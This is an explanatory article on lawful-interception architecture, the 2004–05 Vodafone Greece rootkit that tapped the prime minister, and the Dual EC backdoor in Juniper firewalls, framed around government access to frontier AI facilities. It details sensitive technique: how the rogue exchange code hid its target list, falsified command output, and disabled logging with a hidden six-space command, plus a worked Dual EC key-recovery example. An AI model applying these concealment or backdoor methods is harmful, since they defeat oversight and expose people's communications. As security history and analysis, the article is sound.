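# When Intruders Hijack Government Wiretap Systems, and What It Means for Frontier AI Facilities

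## How government access is built into communications networks

Lawful interception is the copying of a person's communications for a government agency, under legal authority, using capabilities built into the network. Many countries require telephone and internet companies to keep those capabilities ready, some by statute and some through the conditions of an operating licence. This creates a mandated access path, which is any technical or procedural way in that a law or government order requires an operator to provide. In telephone networks the path is usually standing access, which stays in place between uses, rather than access that the operator sets up for one occasion and then removes.

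Intruders have found and used the access paths built for authorised agencies. In 2004 and 2005 they tapped the phones of members of the Greek government through Vodafone Greece's network. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials tie to the Chinese state, had reached the systems American carriers use to answer wiretap orders. Such cases bear on the newer question of whether governments should have a way into the facilities that hold frontier model weights.

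Frontier model weights are the numerical parameters that training produces for the most capable AI models. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or the safeguards the developer runs outside the model. A state might want access to the facilities that hold the weights to test a model, check what a developer has told regulators, investigate an accident or shut a model down. It might also want the model for its own use.

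### One wiretap, from order to agency

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes a detailed design for interception in mobile networks, written by 3GPP, the international partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile telephony. American carriers have their own industry standard, J-STD-025, written to satisfy the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which the U.S. Congress passed in 1994. The two designs have much the same parts under different names.

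Suppose a court authorises the police to tap one mobile number. 3GPP (2025) allows the police to serve the order on the operator electronically or on paper. The order specifies the number, the services to tap (voice, messages, data) and whether the police may have metadata, content or both. It also gives the network address where the operator should send the copies, and a reference that links everything it delivers to the warrant.

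An employee of the operator then enters the order in the interception management system, the software for entering, listing and ending authorised taps, known in Europe as the administration function. Its core is a control function that keeps the master record of all warrants and sends instructions to the network. ETSI assumes that this core always runs on dedicated equipment that only staff explicitly authorised to handle interception can access. The component that relays the instructions may be part of the operator's ordinary infrastructure, but the same staff restriction applies.

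The instructions arrive at one or more points of interception. A point of interception is a function inside a switch, router or other network element, or in a box attached to it, that detects the target's number and copies whatever matches. The call goes through as usual. The copy goes to a delivery function, which converts it from the operator's internal format into an agreed one and sends it to the agency's receiving system. When the warrant expires, the operator removes the target's details from the network. ETSI's requirements (2026) allow this removal to be automatic.

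Orders, metadata and content use separate channels throughout. 3GPP calls the three ports between operator and agency HI1, HI2 and HI3, respectively. One reason for the separation is that some authorisations cover only metadata, as Baker and co-authors point out in an interception design for internet networks. The American standard makes the same split. In *Intercept Solutions for CALEA*, Murman and Clements (2001) warned police departments that they would need different equipment for metadata and content, and ideally a way to recombine the two streams.

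The table sets the two vocabularies side by side. Most of the pairings follow a 3GPP cross-reference, but the American name for the management system comes from a standard by SCTE (2019), the society of cable engineers.

| What it does | European name | American name |
|---|---|---|
| Enters, lists and ends taps | Administration function | Service provider administration function |
| Copies the traffic | Point of interception | Intercept access point |
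| Formats and sends the copies | Mediation and delivery function | Delivery function |
| Receives the copies at the agency | Law enforcement monitoring facility | Collection function |
| Carries orders | HI1 | b-interface |
| Carries metadata | HI2 | Call data channel |
| Carries content | HI3 | Call content channel |

Content is what somebody said or wrote, and metadata is who contacted whom, when, where and for how long. The line between them varies slightly from place to place. ETSI's category for metadata, "intercept related information", includes failed call attempts and the phone's location. CALEA's equivalent, "call-identifying information", covers the origin, direction, destination and termination of a communication. If the police have only the weaker kind of American order, which authorises collecting the numbers dialled and received, the carrier must leave out anything that may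 disclose the subscriber's location, beyond what the telephone number itself reveals.

### What CALEA requires

Section 103 of CALEA requires a carrier to ensure that its equipment can isolate and intercept one subscriber's communications without intercepting anyone else's. The equipment must also be able to isolate the call-identifying information reasonably available to the carrier, and to deliver both the communications and this information to a location outside the carrier's premises. It must do all this unobtrusively, while protecting communications the surveillance order does not cover and keeping the surveillance secret.

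The delivery requirement matters for security because a compliant network must have a link for sending intercepted calls outside it. Monitoring on the carrier's premises is a fallback for emergencies. Under Section 104, the Attorney General also estimates how many taps all the agencies together might run at once, and carriers must have the capacity for them. Carriers therefore build for the expected peak, even if they have few warrants on most days.

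The act does not let law enforcement dictate a network's design or forbid a feature. It exempts private networks and "information services", which include electronic messaging. A carrier must decrypt what a customer has encrypted only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A tap on someone using an end-to-end encrypted app therefore yields connection metadata and unreadable content.

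Industry is responsible for the details. Under *Assistance capability requirements* (2020), a rule of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, a carrier can satisfy section 103 by following a published standard such as J-STD-025. It can build its own system, buy one, or hire an outside firm, which the FCC calls a trusted third party, to go into its network, carry out the intercepts and pass the results to the police. The carrier keeps the legal duties, and the FCC does not require these firms to register.

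The 1994 act was written for telephone companies, but a clause let the FCC extend it to any service that replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service". In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration petitioned the FCC to extend the act. The FCC (2005) concluded that the clause covered broadband providers that run their own lines and "interconnected" internet telephony, which exchanges calls with the ordinary telephone network. It had proposed reading "substantial portion" broadly, so that a service counts if it replaces any part of what an individual subscriber used to get from a plain telephone line.

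The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) gave the newly covered companies until 14 May 2007 to comply, but only 90 days to meet the rules on system security. Converge Digest reported that a federal appeals court upheld the law's extension to these companies.

The extension carried a duty designed for telephone exchanges into networks made of general-purpose computers. In testimony quoted by the security writer Schneier (2025) in *Arguing Against CALEA*, the computer scientist Matt Blaze told Congress that the capability requirements had changed little in three decades while the infrastructure had "changed radically", and that breaking into it was now much like any other computer intrusion. Blaze was arguing for changes to the law, and whether such access can be made safe is still disputed. His description of the engineering is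 harder to contest, since the European design devotes pages to interception functions that run as software on shared, virtualised hardware.

Section 105 of CALEA, a single sentence, deals with unauthorised use. It requires a carrier to ensure that any interception within its switching premises can start only under a court order or other lawful authorisation, and only with the "affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". The second condition means that someone at the company, rather than the police, has to switch on the tap. After Salt Typhoon, it became contentious whether the section also obliges carriers to secure their networks against hackers.

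Another provision of the U.S. Code directs the FCC to implement section 105 through rules on supervising staff and keeping secure records. Carriers file their security plans with the FCC, which keeps them confidential.

### Where an outsider can get in

An intruder can target four parts of this arrangement: the copying function in the network, the management system, the agency's collection system, and the people who receive legal requests. The intruder would gain something different from each.

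The copying function could give an intruder live traffic. A point of interception normally takes its instructions from the management system, but someone with deep enough control of a switch could turn on the copying function directly, leaving the management system with no warrant on file for the tap. ETSI's design makes the control function responsible for auditing the points of interception, which should reveal the mismatch unless the intruder has also altered what the switch reports.

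Points of interception can also leak the target list, the record of which numbers or accounts are under surveillance. 3GPP's *LI security and deployment considerations* ("LI" is lawful interception) ranks this list as the most sensitive information in the whole system and describes an unavoidable trade-off in how operators store it. An operator can load the full list onto every point of interception, so that each one recognises a target as soon as the phone connects. This is the simplest choice but "arguably the riskiest", since a break-in at any one node exposes the full list. Alternatively, the operator can keep the full list at the centre and have each node check each phone against it as the phone registers.

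The query takes time, and a node that is waiting for the answer may miss the first events that the law requires to be recorded. To avoid that, the operator must either delay registration for every customer or briefly store everyone's registration events and delete the ones it has no right to keep. Most jurisdictions require an interception to be complete, which pushes operators towards the riskier choice.

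An intruder gains more from the management system than from a single switch because the system covers the whole network. Read access alone exposes the target list, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from it which of its agents the police have noticed. Write access is worse because each order includes the delivery address, so an intruder able to create an order could in principle choose both whom to tap and where the copies go. ETSI recommends that operators isolate the target list and the administrative system from the rest of their network management, but this recommendation is guidance in an annex, not a formal requirement. 3GPP lets each carrier decide how to protect the list from unauthorised access.

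The agency's collection system sits outside the operator's network, and the 3GPP standards do not cover it. They require the operator to authenticate and encrypt what it delivers, but after that the security of the material depends on the agency. An agency with warrants at several operators holds intercepted material from all of them, along with its own records of whom it is watching and why, so a breach of its system can expose material from networks that were themselves secure.

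The last way in is a forged police request, which requires no technical break-in. FCC rules require every carrier to name a senior officer responsible for interception and to give law enforcement contact details that work seven days a week. Email providers, messaging services and social networks, most of them outside CALEA, also have staff who answer legal demands for stored account data. These people have to decide whether a request really comes from the police, sometimes within minutes and with a life said to be at stake. Section 105 puts a person between the police and the tap, which is a good defence against a hijacked switch, but a convincing forgery is aimed at deceiving that person.

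### Why taps are hard to see

A wiretap is useful only while its subject does not know about it. Someone who hears a click on the line, or notices that calls take longer to connect, will change phones or stop talking. Interception systems must therefore leave no trace the subject could find, and a fault in one must not disrupt anyone's service.

ETSI requires that an interception be undetectable by its subject and by other customers, operators, countries and agencies, including any agency with its own tap on the same phone. Inside the company, unauthorised staff must not be able to tell that an interception is under way, and neither must automated processes, including AI systems. Only authorised parties may know which interception hardware and software are in operational use. A draft security specification from 3GPP (2026) extends this secrecy to record-keeping, requiring operators to log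 interception separately from everything else and to keep interception data out of general-purpose logs.

Each of these rules has a sensible purpose. For example, an engineer who can see the taps could sell the list or warn a friend who is on it. But together the rules hide interception from the people and tools that would normally catch an intruder. Security teams look for odd traffic flows, unfamiliar processes and unexplained log entries. A lawful tap copies a customer's traffic and sends it out of the network by a route that most of the staff may not know about, and an unlawful tap that uses the same equipment looks the same to them.

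The designers provided some checks. ETSI requires operators to protect interception records with a technique such as cryptographic hashing, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. 3GPP's design includes an optional channel that notifies the receiving system whenever a tap starts, changes or stops. The channel would be little help against an intruder who had entered their own delivery address, since the notice would presumably go there too. An agency cannot see taps it did not order, and the network's ordinary engineers cannot see any. Only the operator's few interception staff could notice a tap without a warrant, and only if it appears in the records they are cleared to read.

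## Vodafone Greece, 2004–05: a phone network's tapping function turned on the government

Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including the prime minister and several members of his cabinet. All the targets were customers of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The intruders altered the software in Vodafone's telephone exchanges so that it carried out unauthorised taps that the company's engineers could not see.

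More is publicly known about the technical side of this case than about most intrusions. The computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed it in *The Athens Affair* (2007) from technical records, interviews, and hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, obtained through a freedom of information request. The intruders' identity is still disputed.

### A tapping function without a list of taps

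A mobile call travels by radio to a nearby base station and from there to a mobile switching centre, the exchange that connects it to the other party. Vodafone's exchanges were Ericsson AXE machines, special-purpose computers that can run for decades without a restart. The network encrypted calls on the radio link but not in its core, so anyone who controlled an exchange could copy them unencrypted.

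Ericsson divided interception on its AXE exchange between two pieces of software. The remote-control equipment subsystem, or RES, runs in the exchange and copies a target's calls to a phone line used by the police. The operator's staff enter each court order in the interception management system.

The management system keeps a list of requested taps, and the RES keeps a separate list of running taps. An operator that compares the two should be able to spot a tap that nobody requested.

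Vodafone could not make the comparison because it had only the RES. In early 2003 its technicians upgraded the exchanges to release R9.1 of the AXE software, which included the RES, as Ericsson explained in an accompanying letter. (James Bamford, in The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), dates the delivery to January 2002.) The management system was an optional extra that Vodafone had not bought. Its exchanges therefore contained working code for tapping calls, but its staff had neither the normal means of ordering a tap nor a list of authorised ones.

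Vodafone had little reason to buy the rest, since Greece had no rules yet in force for this kind of interception. The newspaper Kathimerini explained the delay in an account republished by Neos Kosmos. American officials, worried about security at the 2004 Athens Olympics, pressed Greece to improve its wiretapping, which then relied on short-range equipment. In December 2003 the public order ministry met the country's three mobile operators to discuss lawful interception. An election in March 2004 then held up the necessary presidential decree. The new minister, Giorgos Voulgarakis, said in April that the operators needed only a week to prepare, but the games opened in August without a decree.

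The decree took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the rogue code removed. Vodafone ordered Ericsson's full interception package that October and received it in November.

The tapping function in Vodafone's exchanges came as part of a standard product, presumably because operators in other countries had to have it. No Greek law required it. Laws that require interception can therefore leave standing access in the networks of countries that have not yet passed such a law, where nobody has a duty to supervise it.

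### How the rogue code worked

Restarting a telephone exchange cuts off calls, loses text messages and makes emergency services unreachable. Ericsson therefore designed the AXE so that engineers could change its software while it ran. The release that Vodafone used in 2004 had about 1,760 program blocks, each with a small spare region called a correction area. To change what a block does, an engineer replaces one of its instructions with a jump to the correction area, which holds the new instructions. The exchange runs these and then continues.

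The intruders used the same mechanism. Ericsson officials told the parliamentary committee that they had found patches to 29 blocks. Investigators later reconstructed the intruders' program in PLEX, the AXE's programming language, and it came to about 6,500 lines.

The patches made the exchange's central processor start taps directly through the RES. When the prime minister made or received a call, the exchange set up the same kind of connection it would use for a lawful wiretap and sent a copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, which investigators called shadow phones. Someone could listen on the handset or attach a recorder. The patches also sent metadata to the shadow phones by automated text message, including the locations of the phones on the call.

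The intruders put much of their skill into concealment. A normal tap through the RES would have entered the target's number in an official registry inside the exchange. The rogue code instead kept its target list in two areas of memory that it had reserved for itself and that the rest of the exchange had no record of. Engineers could use a command to list the exchange's active blocks, much as a Windows user can open the task manager, but the intruders appear to have altered that command to omit the blocks involved in interception.

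Engineers also normally verify the existing software before they install an update. They print its checksums, which are short codes that change if the software changes. Vodafone's technicians noticed nothing wrong. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect the rogue code made the exchange print the checksums of the original blocks, but they could not confirm this.

The intruders also built a back door so they could return from time to time to change the list of numbers. According to a report by the Hellenic Authority for Communication Security and Privacy (ADAE), the Greek regulator for the confidentiality of communications, they changed the part of the exchange that reads administrators' commands. If someone typed an innocuous command followed by six spaces, the exchange switched off its transaction log and the alarm that should have sounded when logging stopped. It would then accept commands to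 the interception function. The code also created a new user name and password.

This software was a rootkit, a program that alters an operating system and hides the change. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier rootkit on a special-purpose system such as a telephone exchange.

The missing management system would probably not have exposed the taps. Bamford describes its absence as the technical opening that the intruders needed, because the system would have left an audit trail. But the audit compares authorised taps with the taps in the exchange's registry, and the rogue code never wrote to the registry. Even if Vodafone had owned the system and run the comparison faithfully, the two lists would probably have agreed. An audit could have caught this intruder only by reading the exchange's memory in some way that the rogue code did not control. Vodafone's interception function was supposed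 to be dormant, with no active taps. A company that ran lawful taps would at least have had staff whose job was to think about the function.

The case soon became part of the debate over whether governments should require interception capabilities at all. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis noted that Matt Blaze, the computer scientist who later criticised CALEA before Congress, took it as evidence that built-in interception interfaces become inviting targets for abuse. Steven Bellovin, another computer scientist, agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure, both of which Spinellis had found badly lacking at the time. Intruders able to patch 29 blocks of an AXE might have written their own code for copying calls, but they didn't need to, because Ericsson's RES could already duplicate a conversation without disturbing it.

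### The targets and the timetable

The intruders prepared for about two months. They opened accounts for two shadow phones on 6 June 2004, registered three more on 9 June and added the last nine on 4 August. Between 4 and 10 August they installed the code in three exchanges, and by 11 August, two days before the Olympic opening ceremony on 13 August, they had loaded the numbers to be tapped. They installed the code in a fourth exchange at the end of October but did not use it there for monitoring.

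Bamford, citing ADAE's report, adds that the intruders removed some of the code on 28 September, when the Paralympic Games had ended, and installed new code less than a week later. If that is right, someone decided to continue the operation after the games, which is hard to explain if its purpose was to protect them.

The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, his wife, and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. The intruders also tapped the mayor of Athens, Greece's European commissioner, naval staff, senior civil servants and people in the governing party. Other targets were journalists, peace campaigners, civil rights organisations, opponents of globalisation and a Greek-American employee of the United States embassy. ADAE's final count was 106 Vodafone users, according to The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*.

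How much the intruders heard is unknown. Investigators recovered the metadata of the tapped calls, but the exchange did not store the conversations, and nobody has found any recordings. Prevelakis and Spinellis note a general belief that the intruders recorded the calls, since doing so would have been easy.

### Discovery, and the loss of evidence

The intruders exposed their operation by updating their own software. On the evening of 24 January 2005, they changed the code in the fourth exchange, and the new version interfered with text message forwarding, so messages from another operator's customers went undelivered. The exchange automatically generated a failure report. Vodafone took the problem for an ordinary, if odd, fault and asked Ericsson to investigate.

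Ericsson's engineers started with the dumps, which are snapshots of all the programs and data on an AXE exchange, made at regular intervals. In them they found two areas of memory holding phone numbers, and then the rogue programs. The intruders had falsified the exchange's responses to engineers' commands, but not the dumps. Investigators then used older dumps to establish when the tapping had taken place and to compile the full list of targets.

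Vodafone's call records had contained evidence of the tapping for months. Each tapped call produced a simultaneous call to one of 14 prepaid phones, and a statistical comparison of the records might have revealed the pattern. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that phone companies already ran such analyses for marketing.

Ericsson told Vodafone about the unauthorised software on Friday 4 March 2005. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on Monday 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He later told a newspaper that "the company had to react immediately". Removing the software stopped the intruders from listening to the prime minister, but it also warned them and deprived the police of their best chance of finding them.

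While the shadow phones were in use, investigators could have located them by triangulation, comparing the signals that several antennas received from each phone. The phones left other traces too. Somebody added credit to them on 27 January and 18 February, and they were active in the Lycabettus restaurant in Athens on 20 January and 18 February. The head of the Greek intelligence service told investigators that Vodafone's decision meant "our hands were tied".

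Prevelakis and Spinellis's timeline complicates this criticism a little. It shows that the shadow phones made no calls from 4 March onward, starting on the day Ericsson reported its findings and three days before anyone touched the code. Someone at one of the companies may have warned the intruders before the code's removal could alert them. Alternatively, since the phones mainly received calls, the intruders may have had no reason to make one that weekend.

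Vodafone lost other evidence through its ordinary routines. The exchanges' transaction logs might have shown who installed the code, but Vodafone kept them for only five days because it gave priority to billing data, which needed the same disk space. In July 2005, during the investigation, the company upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system. The upgrade erased the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy. Vodafone also destroyed the visitor books covering the January update when their six-month retention period ran out. A state report had found that the last person to enter the exchange before the text messages failed was carrying a visitor's badge.

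The authorities did not make up for these losses. On 10 March, Koronias reported the intrusion to the director of the prime minister's office and to Voulgarakis, the minister. He did not report it directly to the police or to ADAE, which was then about two years old. The police could have seized the affected equipment, but they worried about disrupting the mobile network and relied on interviews and on what Vodafone chose to give them. The government kept the affair secret until February 2006.

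ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reported that the regulator blamed the company for not protecting its network, not reporting the surveillance software, and obstructing the investigation. A news report preserved by News Sniffer put the penalty at €15 million for obstruction plus €503,000 for each of the 106 phones. Those amounts total about €68 million, so the breakdown must be incomplete.

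Vodafone called the fine "illegal, unfair and baseless" and said it would appeal (*Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal*, 2006). It also complained that the inquiry had left out Ericsson. The following September, ADAE fined Ericsson €7.36 million, based on its turnover in Greece (The Register, *Ericsson fined over Olympic phone tap scandal*, 2007). In October, the telecoms regulator fined Vodafone a further €19.1 million for breaching privacy rules (Belic, *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*, 2007).

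Prevelakis and Spinellis thought accusing the two companies was a mistake because it turned victims into defendants, lost the companies' goodwill during the investigation and gave other operators a reason to keep quiet about intrusions. Their argument is good when a company merely failed to stop a very capable intruder, but weaker for the part of the fine that punished obstruction.

### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

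Costas Tsalikidis, a 38-year-old engineer, was in charge of network planning at Vodafone Greece. He was responsible for accepting Ericsson's software for Vodafone and met Ericsson's representatives every month. He offered his resignation at the end of January 2005, but colleagues persuaded him to stay for a while. About a month before his death, he told his fiancée that leaving the company was "a matter of life and death". On 9 March, his mother found him hanged in his apartment. Koronias had ordered the removal of the code the day before, and the government learned of it the day after.

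These circumstances have led to two theories: that he killed himself because his part in the tapping was about to come out, or that somebody killed him because he had discovered the tapping. Prevelakis and Spinellis found that nobody had established any connection between him and the intruders.

The official investigations did not settle how he died. A prosecutor closed the first in June 2006 after finding no sign of a crime, but concluded that the death was causally linked to the wiretapping. In 2012 the family submitted new expert reports, and the authorities reopened the case and exhumed the body. Laboratory tests found no poison, but could not rule it out so many years after the death. They also found a broken hyoid, a small bone in the neck. The break was consistent with strangulation, but the laboratory could not tell whether it happened before or after death. Two of the three coroners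 who reported after the exhumation considered the cause of death unclear. The prosecutor closed the case again in 2014 without explaining why.

The European Court of Human Rights held in *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017) that Greece's second investigation had not met its duty to investigate the death effectively. The court found the evidence inconclusive, with suicide "only one of the possible explanations", and said the prosecutor had not tried to resolve the contradictions. It did not find that anyone had killed Tsalikidis, and it treated the link with the wiretapping only as a further reason why the authorities should have been thorough. The court ordered Greece to pay the family €50,000 in damages, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

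Greek prosecutors opened a third investigation that same month, according to The Press Project's *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder*. It led to murder charges against unknown perpetrators, according to iNFOnews' *Greek phone executive's death in wiretap case ruled murder*. Both headlines are overstated, because charges against unknown people open a search for a culprit and are not a court's finding of murder. In December 2020, the committee that supervises the court's judgments ended its review of Greece's compliance, satisfied that the country had taken the required measures, according to the Council of Europe's *Case of Tsalikidis and Others against Greece and 1 other case* (2020). The review did not determine the cause of death.

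### Who did it

Whoever wrote the code probably had unusual knowledge, because few programmers anywhere can write for the AXE, but many of them lived in Athens. Intracom Telecom, a Greek company, had done a considerable part of Ericsson's AXE development under contract for 15 years, and one of the four exchanges stood on its main campus. Anyone visiting that exchange had to pass through Intracom's gates, so Vodafone and Intracom should each have had a record of the visit. Vodafone destroyed its visitor book, leaving only Intracom's record, which would not have shown visits by Intracom's own staff.

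According to Kathimerini, ADAE concluded in 2006 that the participation of Vodafone insiders had been "absolutely necessary" in some phases of the operation. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought inside help would have made the early stages much easier, but they saw no conclusive evidence of it and considered a remote intrusion possible.

An insider could have been working for someone else. The evidence about the shadow phones points towards the American embassy. When ministers disclosed the affair in 2006, they said the phones had used four antennas in central Athens, with a radius of about two kilometres. The embassy is within that area, but so are many other buildings.

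More specific evidence came in 2011, when ADAE traced four of the phones to a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens, where someone had bought them in June 2004 under the name Markos Petrou. Investigators connected the purchase with the wife of William Basil, a CIA officer under diplomatic cover at the embassy. Kathimerini reported that the shop's manager had identified her as the buyer. In Bamford's account, the manager looked at photographs of the couple and said that she was known to the shop, and the prosecutor concluded that she had acted for her husband.

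One of the shadow phones was also linked directly to the embassy, though accounts differ on how. Bamford writes that somebody moved its SIM card into a phone registered to the embassy, while Kathimerini reports that an embassy SIM card was used in one of the shadow phones. Investigators traced more than 40 calls to and from the embassy, including its main switchboard, Marine guard and FBI office. With another SIM card in it, the same shadow phone had called numbers in Maryland. Some were in Ellicott City, where Basil and his wife had once owned property. Many employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic eavesdropping service, live there.

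An investigating magistrate, Dimitris Foukas, issued a warrant for Basil's arrest in February 2015 on charges that included espionage. By then Basil had left Greece and retired. Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) counted three shadow phones among the Piraeus phones, not four. In October 2016 a prosecutor proposed trying him on spying charges, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*. Basil did not respond to Bamford's requests for an interview, and a cousin in Greece said that he could not have done it. A former CIA colleague said, "All we do is we buy burner phones," suggesting that such purchases were ordinary work for an officer.

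An unnamed former senior American intelligence official, whom Bamford describes as involved in the operation, told him that the NSA had installed the taps to help protect the Olympics, with the Greek government's knowledge and approval. According to the official, the agency was supposed to remove everything afterwards. Instead, it switched the system off but left it in place, and later switched it on again without telling the ambassador or the head of the CIA's Athens station. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, confirm part of the background. They show that the NSA planned to send ten analysts to Athens for the games, and that its hacking unit broke into Greek communications companies while the agency prepared for the games.

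The account would explain why the code appeared days before the opening ceremony and why some of it disappeared briefly after the games. It would also explain why campaigners and cabinet ministers were on the same target list, if the operation began as a watch for threats to the games and later turned to espionage. A former official of the Karamanlis government, asked about the claim of Greek approval, told Kathimerini, "That makes sense. I'm not surprised," but did not confirm it. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director at the time, would not discuss the matter, and Chris Inglis, who became deputy director in 2006, neither confirmed nor denied the agency's involvement.

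However, the claim that the operation was switched back on comes from one anonymous official, and some of the details are hard to reconcile with the technical record. The official said that the Greeks discovered the taps and then triangulated signals that led back to the embassy. But Ericsson found the code by following up undelivered text messages, and Prevelakis and Spinellis list triangulation among the opportunities that investigators missed. The official may have been loosely recalling the antenna records. The leaked passages show that the NSA hacked Greek operators, but they do not mention the AXE patches or name the people whose phones the intruders tapped.

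The evidence is therefore fairly strong that somebody connected with the embassy handled the shadow phones. The claim that the NSA ran the whole operation is plausible and has better support than any rival theory, but is unproven. Nobody has publicly identified who wrote the code, who loaded it into the exchanges or who chose the ministers as targets, and investigators may never find out. After the human rights ruling, iNFOnews reported that investigators had still named nobody as responsible for the wiretapping.

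Other leaked documents show that the NSA routinely exploited foreign interception systems. Bamford describes a top-secret 2012 presentation titled "Exploiting Foreign Lawful Intercept Roundtable", which listed Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest. The agency had about 60 "fingerprints", or ways of recognising data, for companies and industry groups that develop such systems, including Ericsson, Nokia, Motorola and Siemens. Its methods included hacking, making secret arrangements with phone companies and intercepting microwave links from American embassies. In 2014 Ryan Devereaux, Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras reported, also from Snowden's documents, that an NSA programme called SOMALGET was recording virtually every mobile call in the Bahamas and keeping the audio for up to a month. They wrote that the Bahamian government did not know about it, and that the NSA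 appeared to have got in through equipment that contractors maintained for lawful taps in drug cases.

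## Juniper firewalls, 2012–15: a suspected intelligence backdoor given a new key

In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls. Businesses and government agencies use these firewalls to protect their networks and run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic as it crosses the internet. Part of the code allowed outsiders to decrypt that traffic. The intruders had needed to build very little, because NetScreen already relied on Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Anyone who held the right secret number could predict its output. The intruders replaced one of the generator's constants so a different secret number would work.

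No law required Juniper to provide this access, and nobody has proved that a government arranged it. A cryptographer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for federal computer systems, has confirmed that the NSA supplied Dual EC. Press reports on leaked documents support the claim that the NSA kept a secret number for predicting the generator's output, but that claim is still an inference. Only unnamed sources have said that the Pentagon pushed Juniper to adopt the generator.

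### Random numbers and the state behind them

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and computers make those keys from random numbers. A computer collects a little true randomness from unpredictable physical events, and a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps a secret internal state, from which it calculates its next output and its next state. Anyone who learns the state can therefore calculate every later output.

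Software keeps some of these outputs secret as keys and sends others across the network in the open as nonces, numbers used only once. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that a good generator must not let an observer work out its state from the public numbers.

NIST published Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four random number generators in a standard called SP 800-90. NIST included it even though it was much slower than the alternatives and cryptographers in Norway and the Netherlands had shown that its outputs were slightly biased, which is a basic fault in a random number generator.

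### How the secret number works

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The coordinates are whole numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. A fixed rule for adding two points gives a third point on the curve. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ.

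A computer can calculate sQ quickly even when s is nearly 80 digits long, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ. Finding s is called the discrete logarithm problem, and much of modern cryptography depends on it being hard.

Dual EC has two fixed, public points, P and Q. From a state s, it does two things:

- It outputs the x-coordinate of sQ, without the first 16 bits.
- It moves to a new state, which is the x-coordinate of sP.

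Suppose that somebody knows a number e for which P = eQ. Leave the missing bits aside for a moment, and suppose that this person has seen an output and so knows the point sQ. Multiplying it by e gives

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The observer has not learned s, but no longer needs it, and can run the generator forward from the new state. Earlier outputs stay hidden.

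The calculation is small enough to follow on a toy curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with arithmetic that wraps around at 17. Let P be (5, 1) and Q be (9, 16). Whoever picked these points knows that 4Q = P, so e is 4. If the state is 2, the generator outputs 7, because 2Q is (7, 11), and moves to state 6, because 2P is (6, 3). An observer who sees the 7 multiplies (7, 11) by 4, gets (6, 3), and now knows that the state is 6. The next output will be the x-coordinate of 6Q, which is 13. (A second point, (7, 6), has the same x-coordinate as (7, 11), but it leads to the same state.)

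On a curve this small, anyone can find e by trial and error. On P-256, the curve that Juniper used, the person who chooses the points can easily get e, but everyone else would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem. In the method described in Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, that person chooses a secret number, multiplies P by it and publishes the result as Q. Then e is the inverse of the secret number, which is easy to calculate.

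Dual EC releases 240 of the 256 bits of an x-coordinate on P-256, and withholding the other 16 gives little protection. An observer can try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and only about half of them give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. For each of those, the observer multiplies the point by e to get a candidate state, computes the generator's next output from it, and discards the candidate if the real output differs.

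Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they tested it with their own Q, and 32 bytes of output identified the state uniquely in every experiment. They suggested dropping far more of each output, perhaps half, which would have made the attack infeasible because each additional missing bit doubles the number of guesses.

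### Where the standard's Q came from

Shumow and Ferguson objected that nobody had explained where Q came from, so users could not tell whether the designer knew e. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, had already asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret number in Project Bullrun's recipe. Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q in a way that would have made it much harder for them to know the number, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. According to Kelsey, when Ferguson raised the attack with a standards committee in 2005, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure,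 classified way".

NIST kept Dual EC after the 2007 talk, on the grounds that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of its products. NIST withdrew its recommendation, noting that it had not described "the provenance" of the default points (quoted in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, 2016).

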